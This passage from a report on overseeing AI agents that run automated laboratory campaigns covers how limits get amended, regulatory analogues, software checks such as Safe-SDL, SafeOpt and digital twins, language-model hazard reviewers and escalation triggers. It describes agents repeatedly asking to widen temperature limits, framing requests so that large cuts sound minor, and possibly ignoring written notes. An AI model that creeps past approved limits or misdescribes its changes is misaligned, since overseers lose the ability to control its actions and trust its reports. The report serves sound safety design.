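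The rebuild removed valid frameworks as well as impossible combinations. It kept only pcu, added nine links and raised the total budget from 30 evaluations to 80. Each of the other six topologies had six compatible nodes and ten links, so the rebuild discarded 360 valid frameworks, 86 per cent of the total. The first campaign had not scored any of them, and the only evidence against them was a set of zeros for parts that don't fit together. One of the 360 might have beaten 0.502, but the narrower campaign could not have found it.

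Möller and colleagues attribute the small gain to the chemistry, because link length largely determines both pore size and pore volume within one topology. That explanation is convincing for pcu, but also gives a reason to try a second topology.

### Which changes need a new decision?

The changes in these campaigns fall into six kinds according to their effect.

| Effect of the change | Example | Can software apply it without asking? |
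|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits | Refusing plates above 20 microlitres | Yes, if the removed conditions can't run or valid results rule them out |
| Wider limits | From 360 to 2,592 laser dyes | Only by a rule, and up to an outer limit, that a person has already approved |
| New material | Potassium phosphate, a new DNA template | No |
| New objective or metric | Yield alone instead of yield and greenness | No |
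| New tools or data for the agent | Internet access in round 3 | No |
| Larger budget | From 30 to 80 framework evaluations | Only from a reserve that a person has already approved |

A simpler rule would let software apply any change that permits no new runs. It works well for the stricter volume check and for the lower ethanol ceiling in the contact-angle campaign, which removed mixtures the equipment couldn't make. It would also block new reagents until somebody had considered what they might react with.

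But the simpler rule fails in the frameworks example. It would have let software drop 360 valid candidates without asking, because dropping them permits nothing new, even though that cut determined what the campaign could find. Under the stricter condition in the table, software could cut the 2,800 combinations to the 420 that can exist, but a person would have to approve the cut to pcu, the new links and the larger budget. The operator did decide, but by choosing one of three packages. Listing the four changes separately on the screen would have made it easier to accept the cut to 420 and question the cut to pcu.

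A search can also narrow without any amendment. The invented 180° readings kept the contact-angle search away from good mixtures that its limits still allowed. A search for cobalt catalysts in the same study gave every failed calculation a score of −100 or its equivalent. Seven of the eight failures were calculations that didn't settle on a structure, which is weak evidence about the catalyst. The optimizer then used the only one of the four available linkers with any successes in eight of its ten choices. A system that checks only for changes to the approved limits would miss both cases.

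The simpler rule also fails when the agent's tools change. Internet access didn't change which recipes were permitted, yet it came with the largest improvement of the protein campaign. Changing the objective also leaves every limit in place but redirects the search. Both changes need a new decision because they alter which of the permitted runs will happen.

A change of metric can be easy to overlook. In tubes, the cheapest protein recipe cost $422 a gram and another cost $430. On plates, the second recipe made about two and a half times as much protein as the first, although its results varied widely. The choice of vessel therefore determines which recipe is better, but on an approval form it would look like a practical detail.

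Requiring a new decision for every change of method would sometimes be too strict. The protein team first had a second language model score each design, then dropped the scoring, then brought in the rubric. Good recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the rounds without any scoring. A short notice would probably have been enough for that change, but nobody knew this beforehand.

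Budget changes are the easiest to plan for. A reviewer who expects the campaign to need more runs can approve 40 at the start and hold back another 20, to be released if results are still improving and the waste bottle has room. Sometimes the operator wants a larger budget than the agent does. In a search for phosphine ligands, molecules that bind to a metal catalyst, the agent recommended ten more evaluations because the gains were flattening. The operator ordered 20, which added about 7 per cent to the campaign's overall measure of progress.

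### When the agent asks for more room

Suppose the agent in the imaginary heat-producing reaction finds its best yield at 100 °C, the highest temperature it may use, and asks for a limit of 110 °C. Its data support the request, and 110 is close to 100, so the reviewer agrees. If the yield keeps rising with temperature, the next best result will also be at the maximum, and the same argument will support raising the limit to 120 °C, then 130 and 140.

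At the usual concentration, the worst case after a loss of cooling rises from 144 °C under the original limit to 184 °C after four requests, hot enough for the product to decompose. Each step looks small beside the last one, as with the twelve increases of 5 per cent, but here the limit itself moves. This can happen without any bad intention on the agent's part, because each good result at the limit is a reason to move it.

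The joint limit of 160 °C on the worst case would block the second request. The agent might then ask to relax that limit too, pointing out that 30 runs had gone smoothly. A reviewer should give this argument very little weight. The limit is there to protect against a cooling failure, and 30 runs with working cooling provide almost no evidence about what would happen if it failed.

Search spaces can grow in the same way. The laser-dye space became 7.2 times larger in one step. If it had kept growing by that factor, the fourth expansion would have covered the whole catalogue, even though each request would have been described as adding the nearest relatives of the best molecules so far.

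The person who answers a request to change the limits usually sees the current limits beside the proposed ones. If an agent writes the request, it also chooses how to describe the change. "Only valid combinations" was a fair description of the rebuilt framework campaign, but it made a large cut sound minor.

### Keeping the first version in view

A laboratory can guard against this by giving each approved set of limits a version number, never overwriting old versions, and recording which version allowed each run. The screen for a new request then shows both the original and current limits. For the frameworks, the screen would have looked roughly like this.

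| | Original brief | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topologies | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Nodes | Left to the agent | 40 | 6 |
| Links | Left to the agent | 10 | 19 |
| Valid frameworks | Unknown | 420 | 109 |
| Total evaluations | 30 | 30 | 80 |

The first row shows that eight of the nine topologies the operator asked for would be gone. The laboratory can also decide in advance how far the limits may move from the original ones before somebody reviews the whole campaign again, for example 20 °C or three new reagents. Under that rule, the agent in the heating example would get its first two requests if the joint limit allowed them, and the third would start a full review.

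By round 5 of the protein campaign, the same comparison would have shown changes to the DNA, the lysate, several stocks, the reagent list, the model's tools and the scoring of designs, but not to the aim, the protein or the plate format. Those changes are a reason to ask the opening questions again, such as whether the waste from the new reagents is safe to mix. They needn't be refused, since the record depended on at least some of them. The agent could also use version numbers to identify results from the old lysate, so that it doesn't credit a recipe with an improvement that came from better material.

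The most obvious drawback of reviewing changes is the time it takes, which can be modest. The protein campaign's table lists about a dozen separate changes over six months. Reviewing them at an hour each would take about 12 hours, compared with 80 hours to review 480 plates at ten minutes each. Most of the changes also came between rounds, when a review needn't leave the robots idle. Reviewing changes would save less time in a campaign that needs a small amendment every day, and reviewers would soon read the three columns as carelessly as any other prompt.

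The original limits can also be a bad standard, because people wrote them when they knew least. The operator of the phosphine search set a penalty for bulky ligands with a threshold so high that only one of 48 exceeded it. A reviewer who treats the first version as correct will defend mistakes like that one. The laboratory therefore needs a way to adopt a new baseline after a full review. Someone other than the person who approves routine amendments should reset the baseline, because otherwise the limits can shift gradually again from the new starting point. It also helps to sort changes beforehand into those that must wait for approval and those that need only a notice, as medicines regulators do for manufacturing.

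## How do regulated fields approve a range of conditions instead of each run?

A medicines regulator can approve a range of conditions for making tablets, since it can't inspect the settings for every batch before it is made. The company then has to ask again only for certain changes. Chemical plants, animal laboratories and makers of medical software have similar arrangements, which differ in what people must know beforehand and who gives the approval.

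| Field | What somebody approves | What they need to know first | What needs a new decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing | A region of process settings | How the settings together affect quality | Leaving the region or redrawing it | The regulator |
| Chemical plants | Operating limits and procedures | The hazards of the chemicals, process and equipment | Any change except a like-for-like replacement | The employer |
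| Animal research | A protocol | Why the study needs these animals and procedures | Significant changes | Mostly a committee at the institution |
| Medical software | Future changes and the tests for them | The likely effects of those changes | Changes outside the plan | The regulator |

### Settings that make a good tablet

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) sets out the scheme for medicines. ICH is an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. Under Q8, a company can propose a "design space", the combinations of material properties and process settings that it has shown will give a product of the right quality. If the regulator approves the space, working anywhere inside it doesn't count as a change. Moving outside it normally starts a formal process for changing an approved product.

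The company has to earn this freedom by studying the process. In the guideline's example, a team lists the factors that might affect quality, ranks them by how likely, serious and detectable a problem would be, and runs planned experiments on the most important ones. Regulators give more freedom to companies that understand their process better, not to those that simply submit more data. The application should also identify any settings the company never varied, and it would be useful to list these on a campaign's approval card too.

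Q8 calls a setting's range "proven acceptable" if the product meets its quality criteria anywhere in that range while the other settings stay constant. Several of these ranges together do not make a design space. *Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), which reposts official answers to companies' questions, explains that experiments that vary one setting at a time may miss interactions. Only some pairs of settings interact. In one of the guideline's examples, moisture and temperature together affect how much of an impurity forms during drying, while particle size acts independently of both.

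Another example shows that ranges set separately can mislead. In granulation, powder is turned into granules before a machine presses them into tablets. The company in the example wants more than 80 per cent of the drug to dissolve. With parameter 1 at 46, parameter 2 can range from 0 to 1.5. With parameter 2 at 0.8, parameter 1 can range from 43 to 54. Someone who knew only these two results might approve every combination of values within those ranges. The guideline's own combined ranges are narrower, at 44 to 53 for parameter 1 and 0 to 1.1 for parameter 2. The wider ranges cover an area two-thirds larger, and neither series of experiments tested its corners, where both parameters are at their limits.

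The company can use either that smaller box or the full region, which has a curved boundary. The full region permits more combinations, but operators may find the box easier to follow. The joint limit on temperature and concentration in the heat-producing reaction involved the same choice.

A design space can also cover more than the settings of one step. If a drug degrades in solution, the company can limit the total degradation across all steps, much as a lab might limit the total volume in a waste bottle. If the company wants one design space to cover several sizes of equipment, it should define the space with quantities that don't depend on size. For a mixture that vigorous stirring can damage, it could limit the shear rate (how quickly neighboring layers of liquid slide past each other) instead of the stirrer's speed.

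After approval, the company can follow trends in routine production to check that the process still behaves as predicted. It can maintain the mathematical model behind the space without asking the regulator, as long as the space stays the same.

### A replacement that meets the specification

The US regulation for chemical plants, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), leaves most decisions to the employer. It applies only above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of some flammable liquids in one place, so it would not normally cover a robot that mixes a few millilitres at a time.

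Before analysing the hazards of a process, the employer must record what it knows about the process. This includes the toxicity and thermal stability of the chemicals, what happens if the wrong ones mix, the largest amount the plant will hold, and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team then analyses the hazards. At least one member must know the process and one must know the method of analysis. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

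After that, the employer needs a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before each change, somebody has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, which instructions need rewriting and who must authorize it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts.

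The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". A new pump that meets the old one's specification needs no review under this procedure. The exception's scope depends on how detailed the specification is. During the protein campaign, the team switched to a better lysate. If the specification had listed only "bacterial lysate", the new material would have counted as a replacement in kind, but if it had listed the strain and preparation method, a change in either would have needed a decision. A laboratory that wants to use this exception therefore has to decide, before a reagent runs out, which of the reagent's properties matter.

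The guidance attached to the rule says that operators need flexibility within the established limits, and that any operation outside them requires review. It lists common sources of change, including experimentation, a new catalyst, new conditions to improve yield, and revised computer programs. An agent optimizing a reaction in a plant could introduce all of these in a week. Whether each one counted as a change would depend on whether the approved limits and procedures already covered it.

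A minor, well-understood change may need only a checklist and review by one authorized person. A complex change may need a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

Temporary changes get special attention because they have caused several catastrophes. The guidance recommends a time limit for each one, so that it doesn't become permanent, and a check that the equipment and procedures have returned to their original state. Laboratories could do the same. In the protein campaign, where busy periods lengthened some incubations, a temporary amendment would have recorded which plates were affected and when the normal incubation time applied again.

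### Who may change an animal protocol?

Animal research is in one respect the closest of the four to an agent's campaign, because a committee approves work whose results nobody knows yet. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Assessing Efforts to Improve Animal Research* (2024), each institution that receives funding under the federal policy needs a committee of at least five people. They must include a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone from outside the institution.

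Researchers submit a protocol that explains the procedures, the number of animals and the alternatives they considered. The committee weighs the expected benefit against the harm to the animals. For approval to continue, the committee must fully review the protocol at least once every three years.

Many protocols need changes before then. In its *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, sorts these changes by who has to agree to them.

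| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| More pain, a new species, new study objectives, a new lead researcher, or an effect on staff safety | The committee or a member it designates |
| A different anaesthetic or experimental substance, or more procedures on an animal | Office staff, under a policy the committee has approved and after consulting a veterinarian |
| More animals | Office staff, under a policy the committee has approved |
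| Corrected spelling or contact details | Office staff |
| Fewer animals | Nobody |

This resembles the sorting of amendments in agent campaigns, with the useful addition of a veterinarian who checks that the policy suits these particular animals. The veterinarian can send any request to the committee for any reason, and must do so if the policy doesn't cover it. A chemical safety officer could play the same role in a campaign, approving a new solvent from a list but referring anything else to a wider group. The committee must also review its policies at least every three years, so that a convenient exception doesn't continue indefinitely unexamined.

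### Protocol drift

Protocol drift is the gradual departure of animal laboratory work from its approved protocol, often through inattention. Unlike drift inside the limits, it breaks the approval. In one of GAO's examples, a laboratory clipped the tails of five mice for genetic testing without pain relief, which the approved protocol did not include. In another case, about 100 mice died of dehydration or had to be put down while an institution was introducing a new watering system. The committee then required a written plan for the new system. A committee reading only the experimental protocols could easily have missed this change because it involved equipment rather than an experimental procedure.

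It is hard to say how often researchers depart from their protocols. NIH closed about 3,150 cases of noncompliance from 2021 to 2023. About 38 per cent involved a failure to follow a protocol and 16 per cent involved a significant change without approval, though one case could fall into both categories. These are shares of the reported cases, not of all protocols. Institutions reported most of the cases themselves, and NIH generally visited only eight to 12 of about 1,200 institutions a year, so the true number of departures could be much higher.

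Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, studied 74 to 75 research facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The share of continuing reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6 per cent in 2011 to 2.7 per cent in 2015. Researchers continued working during 47.2 per cent of the lapses in 2012, but only 7.4 per cent in 2015. The department was collecting these figures to improve quality, which may have helped, although the figures alone can't show that it did. Laboratory software could prevent work from continuing after an approval expires by refusing any further runs.

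Some outcomes may need to be reported even when the work stayed within approved limits. Under NIH's *Notice on Update to Guidance on Prompt Reporting to OLAW* (2026), institutions must report failures to follow a protocol and significant changes made without approval. They don't normally have to report an animal's injury or death from a procedure within the approved parameters, but they may have to if the outcome is unexpected, such as more deaths than usual. An agent's campaign needs a similar exception, so that a person is told when a run turns the mixture black or blocks a tube, even if every setting was within its range.

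Many institutions check work after approval to look for drift. AAALAC International, an accrediting body, expects such checks, both to confirm that researchers follow the protocol and to find unexpected outcomes (*Post-approval Monitoring of Approved Animal Research Protocols*). Lee, Ahn and Roh (2025) explain in *The status of postapproval monitoring operation* that Korean law explicitly requires a monitoring programme, but no US federal rule does. Half of the 30 people they surveyed in Korean animal research named a lack of staff as a difficulty.

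The survey also asked about remote monitoring, and nine of the 14 reasons people gave against it were about the difficulty of knowing the real situation in the facility. Agent campaigns have the same problem to a lesser degree, because their logs make it easy to compare every requested run with the approved limits, which an animal committee usually can't do. But somebody still has to visit the bench to find a cloudy solution or a light that has moved.

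The committees' decisions are less consistent than their formal procedures suggest. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) describes an experiment in which other committees re-reviewed protocols that 50 US committees had already reviewed and submitted. The first and second decisions were not significantly related. Individual reviewers disagreed about almost everything except the expected pain, the one item for which they had detailed criteria. If chemists are similar, two reviewers could set very different limits for the same campaign. Written criteria for "hazardous" or "unusual" might help more than requiring another approval.

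Varga also found only 19 studies of how these committees perform, just one of which examined whether researchers comply. The animal system is a good source of ideas for laboratories, but its long use is not strong evidence that it works.

### Software that can change after approval

Medical software based on machine learning can improve when its maker retrains it on new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers plan for this with a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued the current version of its advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

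The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the product. The FDA authorizes the planned changes as part of that first application, according to Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm writing about the previous version. The maker can then carry out each covered change without a new application, while some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

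Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes a plan that lists the intended changes, gives the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their effects. Suppose a program finds broken bones on X-rays from three brands of scanner. The plan might allow the maker to add a fourth brand. It would specify the images for retraining, the separate images for testing, and the share of fractures the new version has to find. The maker can release the new version if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for pneumonia.

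The regulator therefore judges the test before anyone knows the result. This makes it harder for the maker to relax the standard after a disappointing trial, as the flow-chemistry operator did by asking for a third attempt at a failed measurement.

A laboratory could write such a plan for a new lysate. The team would run four copies of each of six old recipes in both the old and new lysates, using 48 wells. In the protein campaign, copies of the same recipe typically varied by about 17 per cent of their average. If the errors are independent, the average of four copies has a standard error of 8.5 per cent, and the ratio between the two lysates has a standard error of about 12 per cent for one recipe and about 5 per cent when averaged over all six. A real difference of 15 per cent would usually show up in the six-recipe average. The plan could allow the switch if the new lysate made at least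 as much protein, and require the team to give the agent the ratio.

The rule for enlarging the laser-dye search described how the list of molecules could grow, which is the first part of such a plan, but it included no test that new molecules had to pass. In a physical campaign, the test might be a compatibility check on each new reagent before the robot uses it.

Change control plans work less well when useful changes are hard to predict. A plan that named only GPT-5's top few suggested reagents would have left out potassium phosphate, which ended up in all the best protein recipes. A plan that covered every available salt would have included it, but the reviewer would have had to judge many more combinations.

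### Permission to explore

An objection to copying any of these schemes in a laboratory is that a drug company studies a region before asking for permission to work in it, whereas an agent's operator asks for permission to study it. Q8 doesn't apply to submissions made during a drug's clinical research stages, although it recommends considering its principles then. A design space might come at the end of a campaign, so it can't be a condition for starting one.

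The flow-chemistry campaign on RoboChem-Flex shows how much evidence such a condition would require. Even a simple model of how its seven settings affect the yield, singly and in pairs, has at least 29 numbers to estimate: one for the average, seven for the separate effects and 21 for the pairs. Estimating them all to predict the yield across the region would have taken at least 29 runs, more than the 23 valid runs in the final record of the search.

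Unlike a design space, which needs evidence that every point inside it gives a good product, a campaign can be approved without knowing the yield everywhere, because bad yields are acceptable as long as they do no harm. The plant rule's list of hazards is therefore a better model for the evidence a laboratory should gather before the first run. Even without knowing which conditions will work best, chemists can often calculate a temperature rise or look up which chemicals must not mix. They can then set joint limits on the hazards they understand, as Q8 encourages.

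This leaves hazards that nobody can predict, such as a new, unstable by-product. Small quantities are the main protection against these, so the approval should fix the volume of each run as firmly as its temperature. Success at one millilitre shouldn't count as permission to run 100 millilitres. Q8 similarly requires a company to justify applying a design space from small equipment to full production.

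Optimizers also use an approved region differently from factories. A factory already has a process that works and may adjust it to cope with a wetter batch of powder. An optimizer can spend dozens of runs in a corner of the region that a factory would never visit. An error in the boundary of a design space might therefore do no damage in a factory for years but could cause damage on the first night of a campaign. The boundary needs more margin or closer monitoring when an optimizer chooses the runs.

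The schemes also define a change according to what they protect. NIH lets researchers use fewer animals without seeking approval, because its rules concern the animals' welfare, but a study with too few animals may show nothing and waste the ones it used. Under Q8, by contrast, making a design space smaller counts as changing it. A campaign approval has to protect people, materials and the quality of the search, so a list of changes borrowed from one field will be incomplete.

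Finally, these fields' review intervals don't transfer to campaigns run by agents. Five years between hazard studies may suit a plant that keeps making the same product, and three years may suit an animal protocol. An agent can finish a campaign in less than a week, so the timing of reviews needs to depend on the number of runs, the age of the stock solutions or how far the conditions are from those someone has already examined.

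## Which automatic checks can act between human approvals, and what do they miss?

An agent may make dozens of runs between two human decisions, so software has to enforce the limits during that time. The simplest automatic check tests whether a proposed run is in the approved set. The Toronto server and the schema for GPT-5's plates both did this; the server compared each requested well with the approved list. The check takes a fraction of a second and works equally well at any hour.

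This check is only as good as the set of permitted conditions and chemicals. In the heat-producing reaction, separate ranges for temperature and concentration permit the run at 100 °C and 1.2 moles per litre, which could reach 206 °C if the cooling failed. Software that worked correctly would still accept this dangerous run. Lists of chemicals can also be too loose. An entry for "hydrogen peroxide" covers both the 3 per cent solution that pharmacies sell and a 50 per cent solution that can set fire to organic material. Software can tell them apart only if both the list and the stock record give the strength.

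### From a run's settings to the state of the laboratory

A run's safety depends on the state of the laboratory as well as the run's settings. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for protecting automated laboratories, therefore limits the state of the whole laboratory, including equipment temperature and pressure, the stock of materials and the robots' positions. It calls the permitted states the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Each limit is a function cᵢ(x) of the state x, and a state is permitted if cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i.

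The joint limit on temperature and concentration can be written in this form as temperature + 88 × concentration − 160 ≤ 0. The 20-gram cap on waste can be written as grams already in the bottle + 2 − 20 ≤ 0, where 2 is the number of grams the next run adds.

Safe-SDL also requires a simulation before any hardware moves. When the agent submits a request, the system reserves the equipment, reads its sensors, and simulates the whole step, not just its end point. It sends commands to the hardware only if the simulated step stays within the limits, and afterwards it checks that the laboratory has reached the intended state. In the paper's example, an agent wants to add all the catalyst at once, and the simulation predicts that the temperature would shoot up to 300 °C. The software rejects the request, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Both requests use the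 same amounts, so a check on amounts alone would accept both.

Another safeguard, the control barrier function, acts during the run by limiting how fast the system's state can approach a boundary. Suppose the boundary is 160 °C, and the mixture may warm each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining gap. It may then warm by 6 °C a minute at 100 °C, and by 1 °C a minute at 150 °C. If the agent's program sets a rate of 3 °C a minute at 150 °C, the controller reduces it to 1 °C a minute.

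This works only while the controller can change the temperature fast enough. If the reaction warms the mixture by 5 °C a minute and full cooling can remove only 3 °C a minute, no available command satisfies the rule. The correction also changes the experiment, so the laboratory has to record the heating that the mixture actually received. Otherwise, the optimizer will attribute the result to the heating it requested.

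Most of this is still a proposal. Safe-SDL leaves results from deployment to future versions. It presents the catalyst episode as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give measured temperatures. It also defines useful measures, such as incidents per hour and the share of safe operations that the software wrongly refuses, without reporting values for them. Parts of the design exist in working systems. UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, checks resources and safety rules before it acts and reads sensors afterwards. Osprey, another control system, requires a person to approve a plan before the agent touches hardware.

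*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for an agent that writes and runs code for a trapped-ion experiment. The system specifies, for each operation, what a human must authorize and what the agent may decide. The gate is meant to stop bad code from damaging the apparatus, a hazard that is easier to define than an unexpected reaction.

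### Learning where the safe region ends

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that known limits are easy to enforce because software can calculate them before a run. Safe Bayesian optimization is for the harder case where nobody has a formula for the hazard, and the program has to learn it from the runs while trying not to cause an accident.

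The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out how it works. People supply some starting conditions that they know to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a number L, the steepest rate at which the safety measure could change. After each run, the surrogate gives a lower bound l(x) on the safety measure at each point x. The program then admits a new point x′ if some point x in the safe set satisfies

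l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two points.

Suppose the safety measure is the margin between the highest temperature the mixture reaches and the temperature at which it becomes dangerous. At 60 °C the lower bound on this margin is 20 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). The chemists assume that the margin shrinks by at most 2 K for each degree of extra heating, so L = 2, and they set h = 0. The rule gives 20 − 2 × 10 = 0 for 70 °C, which the program admits, and −2 for 71 °C, which it rejects. If a run at 70 °C then raises the lower bound there to 12 K, the safe region extends to 76 °C.

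If the true steepness is 3 K per degree, the margin at 70 °C could be 20 − 3 × 10 = −10 K, and the program would have admitted a dangerous run while following its rule. It would also probably choose that run early, because SafeOpt picks the most uncertain of the admitted points that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that these points usually lie on the edge of the safe region.

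The lower bound can be wrong too. It is the predicted margin minus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation. In the example, a predicted margin of 26 K, a standard deviation of 3 K and a multiple of 2 give the bound of 20 K. If the true standard deviation is 6 K, the bound should have been 14 K, and the safe region should have stopped at 67 °C.

Researchers have tried to rely on fewer assumptions. The quadrotor paper drops L and uses the surrogate's own bounds, which makes the method depend more on the surrogate. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* cites a 2019 study in which wrong settings for the Gaussian process led to safety violations. A newer method, LoSBO, keeps L and drops the surrogate's bounds. It subtracts the largest error that noise could cause from the measured value, then applies L. This removes the need for a correct statistical model, but somebody still has to know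 L and the largest error. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) reviewed 18 algorithms and left open how to estimate an unknown L.

Chemistry adds two difficulties for SafeOpt. First, its rule relates changes in hazard to the distance between conditions, which is natural to define for temperatures but not for catalysts on a list. Second, each run has to measure the hazard, so SafeOpt can't learn what it needs from a campaign that records only yields. Even a temperature probe can't show the safety margin that would remain if cooling failed, which a laboratory would have to calculate or measure separately.

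Many laboratory campaigns use constrained Bayesian optimization, a related but less cautious method that allows some constraint violations and learns from them. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) gives the example of growing silicon films as fast as possible while keeping five measures of quality within set ranges. In another search, the optimizer tested perovskites, a family of crystals, and learned from the results which were unstable. An occasional violation is acceptable in these cases because a poor film or a decomposed crystal wastes only one sample.

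In studies that measured violations, the safe methods reduced them but did not eliminate them. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study that used safe Bayesian optimization to tune equipment for separating isotopes and had about 80 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary search. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) tested a variant of SafeOpt that lets the user choose an acceptable rate of violations and falls back on standard conditions when it can't find a better option that looks safe enough. On a chemical-reaction task, the variant stayed below the chosen rate, while ordinary optimization with no safety limit far exceeded it.

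If safe optimization allows limits to be broken in 5 per cent of runs, a campaign of 50 runs could break a limit two or three times and still meet its target. That is more acceptable for a limit on impurities than for one on explosions, so safe optimization is better suited to lesser hazards, within fixed limits on the serious ones.

### A dry run on a digital twin

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (October 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that tests robot commands on a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment, before the robot carries them out. The twin stays up to date between runs and tracks the position of each item, the volume and height of the liquid in each well, and the number of unused pipette tips. When an agent submits a block of commands, such as a series of dilutions, VERID runs the block on a copy of the twin and rejects it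 if a command would draw from an empty well or pipette into a plate with its lid on. VERID repeats the check just before the robot starts, because the deck may have changed since the agent's first attempt.

The researchers tried VERID in three case studies with food colouring and water. Four problems in the first two studies show where a digital twin helps.

| Problem | Did the simulation catch it? | How it came to light |
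|---|---|---|
| Eight pipette tips were too wide for a trough | Yes | The simulation rejected the move |
| Each dilution step diluted the dye too little | No | The agent saw it in the absorbance data; a person found the cause on video |
| Seven tips delivered about 41 per cent more than the eighth | No | The agent saw it in the data and ran tests to find the cause |
| Communication failed in the middle of a run | No | The run stopped; the twin's records let it resume where it had left off |

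The twin correctly rejected the use of eight tips because they spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. A person reading the commands would have struggled to notice a difference of 0.8 mm. The rejection led the agent to mix the dye with seven tips instead, which caused the uneven volumes in the third row. The twin could not detect this fault because it didn't track the film of liquid left inside used tips.

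The dilution problem was larger. Each step should have halved the concentration, but it diluted the dye only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. At a factor of 1.5, a series of 11 dilutions would leave about 24 times as much dye in the last well as intended. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched side-view video and saw that the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the floor partly blocked the openings. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over the full height brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. The simulation had accepted the original commands because all of them could be carried out.

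In the third case study, agents worked without supervision to identify unknown mixtures of dyes from camera images. One agent added small amounts of concentrated dye, which overloaded the camera's red channel and made its answers worse. It then wrote down limits on dye strength and transfer volume for later agents. An agent that began with those notes finished with an average error score of 58, against 307 for the first agent. The two faced different mixtures, so the notes may not explain the whole improvement. Failed runs can still suggest new limits, but a person should add any that matter for safety to the software's checks, because an agent can ignore a note.

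VERID also has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but experiments with food colouring and water could not seriously test them. The study also doesn't report how often the simulation rejected a sound block, which a laboratory would want to know before relying on it overnight. If half the rejections are mistakes, people will soon look for a way to turn the check off.

### A language model as hazard reviewer

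VERID can apply a rule about two chemicals only if somebody has written it. A language model could look for hazards that the rules leave out. El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that appeared in June 2026, is meant to do this. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to assess hazards before a person approves a campaign's limits. They haven't yet connected it to their system, so the Toronto campaign doesn't show how many hazards the agent would find or how often it would raise a false alarm.

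*LabSafety Bench* (2024) gives a rough idea of how earlier models performed as reviewers. It contains 765 questions about laboratory safety and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model has to identify hazards or predict what could go wrong. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards. Those models are older than Claude Opus 5, which ran the Toronto screen, and newer models probably do better, but the scores are still a reason to test a reviewer before trusting it.

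Even a fairly good reviewer can miss something in a campaign with several hazards. A model with a 70 per cent chance of finding each of five hazards, independently of the others, would find all five only 17 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each hazard to 95 per cent would increase that to 77 per cent. Asking the same model again may not help much, because it could overlook the same hazard twice. In Liverpool, GPT-5.1 often repeated its mistake about the platinum salt when the researchers restarted it.

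*LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of models that use both images and text, found significant weaknesses in how they interpreted complex laboratory risks. The models have difficulty recognising transparent glassware, which is common in laboratories. Cameras can still help detect hazards that don't appear in a list of proposed conditions. *Visual language model-powered system for safety monitoring and robot decision-making* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model to check camera images for missing protective equipment and fires.

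A laboratory can make good use of a model that reviews runs for hazards imperfectly if the model can refuse a run or refer it to a person but can't permit one that a fixed limit forbids. A missed hazard would then leave the laboratory no less safe than it was without the model, provided that people don't relax the other checks because of it. A false alarm would cause some delay. The model should also receive the recipe and the stock records directly. If it reads only the agent's summary, an error there will carry over into its review.

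### When should a campaign stop and ask?

Checking a proposed run reveals little about whether the campaign as a whole is going well. To monitor the campaign, a laboratory can set escalation triggers, which pause the work until a person decides what to do. Four useful triggers are repeated failures, results far from the prediction, experimental conditions far from those of any earlier run, and falling performance.

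The exact rule for counting failures matters. RoboChem-Flex was set to halt after five bad analyses in a row, but occasional good results kept resetting the count. Stopping after two zero yields in any three consecutive runs would have paused the campaign before the last three runs of that night. This stricter rule also stops healthy campaigns more often. Two of the 23 runs in the final record gave no product. If every run had that same chance of failing, independently of the others, the two-in-three rule would stop about a quarter of 23-run campaigns, while the five-in-a-row rule would stop about one in 10,000. When reagents are expensive, pausing a quarter of campaigns unnecessarily may be acceptable.

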